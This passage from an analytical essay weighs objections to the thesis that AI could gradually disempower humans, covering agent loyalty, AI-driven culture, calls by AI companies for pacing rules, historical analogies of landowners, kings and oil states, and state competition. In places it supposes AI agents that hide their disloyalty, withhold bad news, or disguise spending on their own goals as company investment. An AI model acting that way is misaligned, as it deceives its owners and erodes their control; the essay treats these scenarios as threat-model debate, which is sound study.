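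Krier's proposal also depends on agents being loyal to their users. He expects competition to ensure this, because people will quickly identify disloyal agents and switch to others very easily. But the Project Deal employees did not identify weak agents, which should be easier to spot than agents designed to hide their disloyalty. Switching may also become harder. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, expects people to bring their own agents to market eventually, but warns that large platforms could shut out outside agents and keep the gains for themselves.

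### Copying people who flourish

Davidson extends the defense to culture, arguing that people will copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit replied that this takes people's wants as given, when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence right-wing discussion in the United States. He thinks these accounts affect Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them.

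Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, so they will still control how it influences what they want. He also thought that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced Musk's power. For example, an idea that left Musk addicted to his phone would not spread by imitation.

The answer about ownership is weak, because owning a content company doesn't make someone want good content. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that people already run clickbait sites for money. An owner choosing between El and Zou's two versions of Qwen would earn more from the one that spread more disinformation on social media.

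Davidson's point about imitation is stronger, but it works best for visible harms such as phone addiction. People would not see the harm in a gradual shift in what they regard as a good life, because they would judge who is flourishing by the new standard. A commenter suggested a different defense. Once AI content is nearly as engaging as content can be, a group with 1% of the resources could make content that matches the appeal of everyone else's. People could then choose content that is good for them without giving up any entertainment, if they still wanted to.

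### AI companies ask for rules

AI companies are a test of how far a firm can hold back when its rivals do not. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

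In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) then asked for binding rules, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic, on its own, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

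Competition evidently leaves room for some voluntary restraint, but apparently not much. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's position in making its request also resembles that of the firms in the AI layoff trap. Each of those firms would lose by holding back alone, but all of them could gain from a rule that binds everyone.

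David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave another explanation when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for example through testing requirements that large companies can afford and newcomers can't. The charge has some support from an earlier episode, in which Anthropic circulated a draft law that safety advocates considered weaker than the main bill in Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

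Both explanations could be true, since a company that would lose too much by slowing down alone may still prefer rules that suit it. Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence either way, because an executive risks little by expressing it. The proposed waiting period is more informative. It would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so a wish to burden newcomers doesn't explain the proposal well. Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait on its own and asks for 60 to 90 days when its rivals would have to wait too.

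## Historical evidence on owners and states

Even a company with no human customers and no human staff has owners. If the owners are people, the company has to earn money for them, and they can spend it on whatever they want. This is the strongest later version of the market objection, because it would hold even for the production web, the network of automated firms that trade mainly with one another. Both sides rely largely on historical evidence, since landowners and kings also lived on what they owned, and some governments live on oil revenue.

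### Why income should flow to people

Davidson's argument starts with the division of business income into wages and returns to the owners of capital. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and finds that labor's share of income falls toward zero. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income then goes to owners, who are human.

Davidson also argues that AI systems would have little to save even if they did earn wages. People can copy them cheaply, so competition among the copies would push their pay down toward the cost of the computing power they run on. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital, since owners can give up oversight and keep their shares.

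Duvenaud replied that the argument about low pay would also apply to companies in competitive industries, which spend most of their revenue on costs. Yet some of these companies earn a surplus, reinvest it and gain a lasting advantage. He added that an AI could blur the line between its own consumption and business spending. Suppose an AI that manages a mining company buys a computing cluster and records it as an investment. If the cluster mostly serves the AI's own goals, the shareholders have lost money even though they still own all their shares. Davidson called this a distinctive way for an economy to tip toward AI systems' goals, and noted that it would work even if they earned no wages.

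Whether gradual disempowerment happens depends on how well AI systems serve their users. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts it is plausible if AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend are available and cost little more than others. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had earlier replied similarly to the production web scenario, arguing that people who dislike where firms are heading could ask their AI systems what to do about it and then redirect the firms. In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, a critic asked how shareholders would ever lose their purchasing power. Most shareholders today have little idea what their companies are doing, but they still receive the profits.

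This defense depends on people wanting good advice, and they may not. Someone may want both to stay wealthy and to avoid bad news, and an AI that withholds bad news is still doing what its user prefers. Christiano has argued that such neglect does limited harm. Suppose people hold 99% of all resources but use only a tenth of them to influence the long-term future, while AI systems with other goals hold 1% and use all of it that way. The AI systems then get roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%, and people keep the rest.

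One of the paper's co-authors answered that owners might knowingly accept a deal in which they stay rich for a century and their AI then does as it pleases. Each owner who accepted would gain an advantage in the meantime, which would pressure the others to accept too. Davidson doubted that this counts as AI serving people, because an owner could hand over control to a system that represents the owner's interests.

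### The English landowners

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge compares future human owners to the aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. A small landowning class held most of the capital and ran politics. Industry then needed huge investments in factories, canals and railways, which should have favored people who already had capital. Yet within 100 to 200 years the landowners had lost most of their influence, in many countries without violence.

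Millidge thinks this happened because the new wealth came in unfamiliar forms and mostly went to new firms. A landlord knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on the same site would earn, so the landlord couldn't charge the industrialist as much as the site was worth. An industrialist could also start with a small loan and one mill, then use the profits to expand without selling shares. Investing in everything would solve the problem in principle, but investors can buy only what is for sale, mostly established companies. Even when they pick the right company, its managers know far more about it than they do.

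Millidge adds that these losses compound, so that even a 1% leak to newcomers in each round eventually leaves the original owners with almost nothing. The speed depends on the size of the leak. Suppose the economy doubles every round, and the original owners receive 99% of the growth on their capital, while newcomers receive the other 1% plus all the growth on their own. The original owners would still hold about half of all capital after 138 doublings. If they received only half of the growth on their capital, their share would fall below half within three doublings. Millidge guesses that established owners have usually received less than half of the value, and the argument depends on that guess much more than on compounding.

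The historical record is also more mixed than the comparison suggests. Some aristocrats invested in industry early, such as the Duke of Bridgewater, who opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester. One commenter on Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors, because 18th-century Europe had perhaps three to four million nobles and few of their descendants live on rents from land.

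Land ownership in England is still concentrated. La Vie des idées' *The Oligarchs Charter* cites a 2019 analysis by Guy Shrubsole in which less than 1% of the English population owns over half of the country's land. The aristocracy and gentry have kept a good deal of land, but companies, oligarchs and bankers now own about as much.

Besides missing out on industry, British landowners lost income from their estates when farm prices fell rapidly in the last quarter of the 19th century. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Expropriating the rich*, many male aristocrats responded by marrying American heiresses with large dowries. Owners of anything that AI makes cheap could also lose income, even if they invest sensibly in everything else.

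A more basic limit of the comparison is that the industrialists were people with a legal right to own property. Landowners lost ground to other human owners, and most people were better off for it. For human owners as a whole to lose out in the same way, AI systems would have to own capital or control it in practice. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that the human owner of a corporation run by an AI system would have no natural reason to let its assets serve the AI's private goals. But a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper expects the barrier against AI rights to be the most important safeguard and the first to weaken.

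### Who can buy shares in AI companies?

As a modern example of owners missing out on new wealth, Duvenaud wrote in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Securities rules largely reserved direct purchases for wealthy or professional investors. But anyone could buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, or in Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI. A few funds open to small investors also held shares in the private companies.

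His statement is less accurate in late 2026. xAI became part of SpaceX in February, and Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) drew on a securities filing by Anthropic, of the kind companies make when they offer shares to the public. But anyone who has to wait for a public listing misses all the growth before it. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, when it was still private.

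Another participant in the exchange noticed that such rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly as they exclude ordinary people. The example therefore supports a prediction that wealth will concentrate among well-connected investors, but gives little reason to think that people as a whole will lose their wealth to machines.

### The king's tax office

Kulveit's example of lost control is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from offices that collected customs for the king from around the 13th century. The early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. Today's king has almost no say, although the office still bears his title. Kulveit thinks AI-run organizations could likewise collect income in the name of human owners who have little influence over how it is used.

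A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Louis XVI's execution in France gave later British kings another reason to give way. On this reading, the parallel for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and surrender in others, an older worry that is supposed to be distinct from gradual disempowerment. The commenter also suggested that talented writers, most of them commoners, persuaded some rulers to share power, which resembles the earlier exchange about AI and culture.

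Both accounts fit part of the history. Force settled who was supreme, but some of the later steps were peaceful. In 1760, George III gave up the income from the crown's estates in return for a fixed annual payment. His successors have kept palaces and a public income, much like the small permanent rent that Duvenaud considers plausible for humanity. The crown case shows that a title can long outlast the power that came with it, but not that owners lose control without a fight. It also involved control passing to other humans rather than to AI.

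Kulveit thinks that what happens to a government's leaders depends on whom its AI systems serve. If the systems serve the state as an institution, officials end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve one person, such as a president, the country moves toward a personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the government would resist. He thinks the head of a large organization often serves the organization more than controls it. Davidson asked in response why officials wouldn't foresee the danger and change the systems' goals. A minister who can still replace the systems has more power than Kulveit suggests, but only while someone in the office can tell when the systems need replacing.

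### What ownership protects

If the owners' version of the objection is correct, the people protected are those who own things. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of US households own close to nine-tenths of the shares held by households. Davidson expects wealth to end up in few hands, and Greenblatt worries about people using AI to seize power. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether everyone loses influence or only most people do.

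Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how the narrower outcome might come about. Once elites no longer need other people as workers and soldiers, they have less reason to pay for public education or a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as an extreme risk rather than a forecast. Cowen, by contrast, expects decentralized AI with many human owners. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on whether the best systems continue to need enormous investment. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a related argument that AI that replaces labor would limit social change by entrenching those who already hold power.

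Owners also need someone to enforce their claims. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen 2021) draws on Jeffrey Winters's argument that the very rich in democracies no longer defend their property themselves but rely on the state's bureaucracy. Davidson asked why this would matter more after AI, since property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud answered that wages limit the damage, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

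In February 2026, Kulveit published *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay on how economists model a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. He argues that these models usually assume secure property, human consumers and stable human preferences, and that advanced AI could undermine all three. His examples are Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* and Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He writes that a property right is often an entry in a database that a state or company runs, and is worth only as much as the power behind it. An economist commenting on the essay largely agreed and said that journals make it hard to publish work that departs from the usual assumptions.

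Kulveit supports his case with the example of an analysis that rests on ten assumptions, any of which could reverse the result if wrong. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and it would equally weaken any long chain of reasoning, including the one that leads to gradual disempowerment. His questions to economists are more useful. He asks whether AI systems own capital in their models, how the models treat AI consumption, and what kind of government goes with the economy they describe.

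### States that live on oil

The last of those questions matters because most proposals for supporting people without capital rely on the state to tax AI and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then lose the leverage they had when the government depended on their taxes, and would depend on it for their income, which would give it leverage over them.

The historical evidence is the rentier state, a state funded largely by outside income such as oil revenue. Its citizens pay little tax and tend to take less part in politics, while the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. It might also need fewer soldiers and police, who have sometimes refused to act against their own people.

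The record of oil states is more mixed than some authors claim. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly groups Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose citizens have limited political influence but receive extensive public services, so their situation resembles relative disempowerment. Venezuela, where incomes collapsed in the 2010s, is closer to absolute disempowerment.

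Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy with generous public services. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which supports the token tax paper's advice to pass tax laws before governments lose their reason to care. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and taxpayers, so its example can't show whether democracy would survive without that need.

The Gulf states pose a different problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Foreign workers do much of the work there but have almost no political rights. People can have little influence even when an economy depends heavily on them, especially if each of them is replaceable.

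### Competition between states

Duvenaud argues that democracy spread because of rivalry between states. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies, and their rivals had to follow. In this account, competition served people because they were useful. He describes liberal democracy in the interview with Wiblin as a historical aberration that AI could end. The argument resembles the market objection, with states in place of firms.

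*Good Government Bad Government* (The American Interest, 2014) describes how Prussia had to open its bureaucracy to the middle classes after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. But it also describes how the Mamluks and Ottomans built fairly modern administrations by capturing young men abroad and raising them as soldiers and officials. In West Africa, the growing slave trade encouraged the rise of states such as Dahomey, which lasted until European conquest.

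*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes et al., 2024) offers a more general account that can cover all of these cases. It argues that competition forces states to adopt effective practices, whether or not those practices help people. New technology can change which practices are effective. Mass education was useful to a state that needed factory workers and conscripts, and it may be less useful to one that needs neither.

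Rivalry is not the only explanation for democracy. Cohn (2010), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters*, summarizes research in which elites share power to prevent a mass rebellion. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the familiar idea that foreign threats make rulers extract more from their subjects, since rulers facing rivals at home try to maximize their resources even without foreign threats. If democracy arose mainly from fear of rebellion, it would still be at risk, because AI surveillance and automated police could make rebellion much harder. It would be safer if it rested mostly on beliefs and laws that people continued to defend.

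Duvenaud expects governments to face pressure from their own citizens as well. If 30% or 40% of people had no work, many could protest full-time, and he thinks a state that tolerated this would collapse. Wiblin pointed out the tension in people losing political power because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud accepted this description and added that governments would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work.

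Selection among states is also weaker than selection among firms. Conquest has removed few states since 1945, and badly run countries can survive for decades. States copy successful rivals, as Prussia did, but they have time to choose what to copy.

### Correction through politics

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual disempowerment paper describes only feedback loops that make matters worse, while real societies also resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but those revolts had little lasting direct effect. Jedlička thinks today's displaced professionals may be better at organizing than those workers were, and that differences between the United States, the European Union and China make a single worldwide outcome unlikely.

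In a recent example, US voters decided local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and that most would restrict construction in some way. The data center industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

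These are externalities, and people who bought nothing from the data centers responded to them by voting. The results are evidence against Duvenaud's prediction that voters will not get a say on matters that governments consider important enough. But most of these voters were objecting to effects near their homes, and a developer who loses in one town can build in another. A national limit would be harder for developers to avoid. It would also be a harder test of voters' influence, because the government would have to accept that rival countries might keep building.
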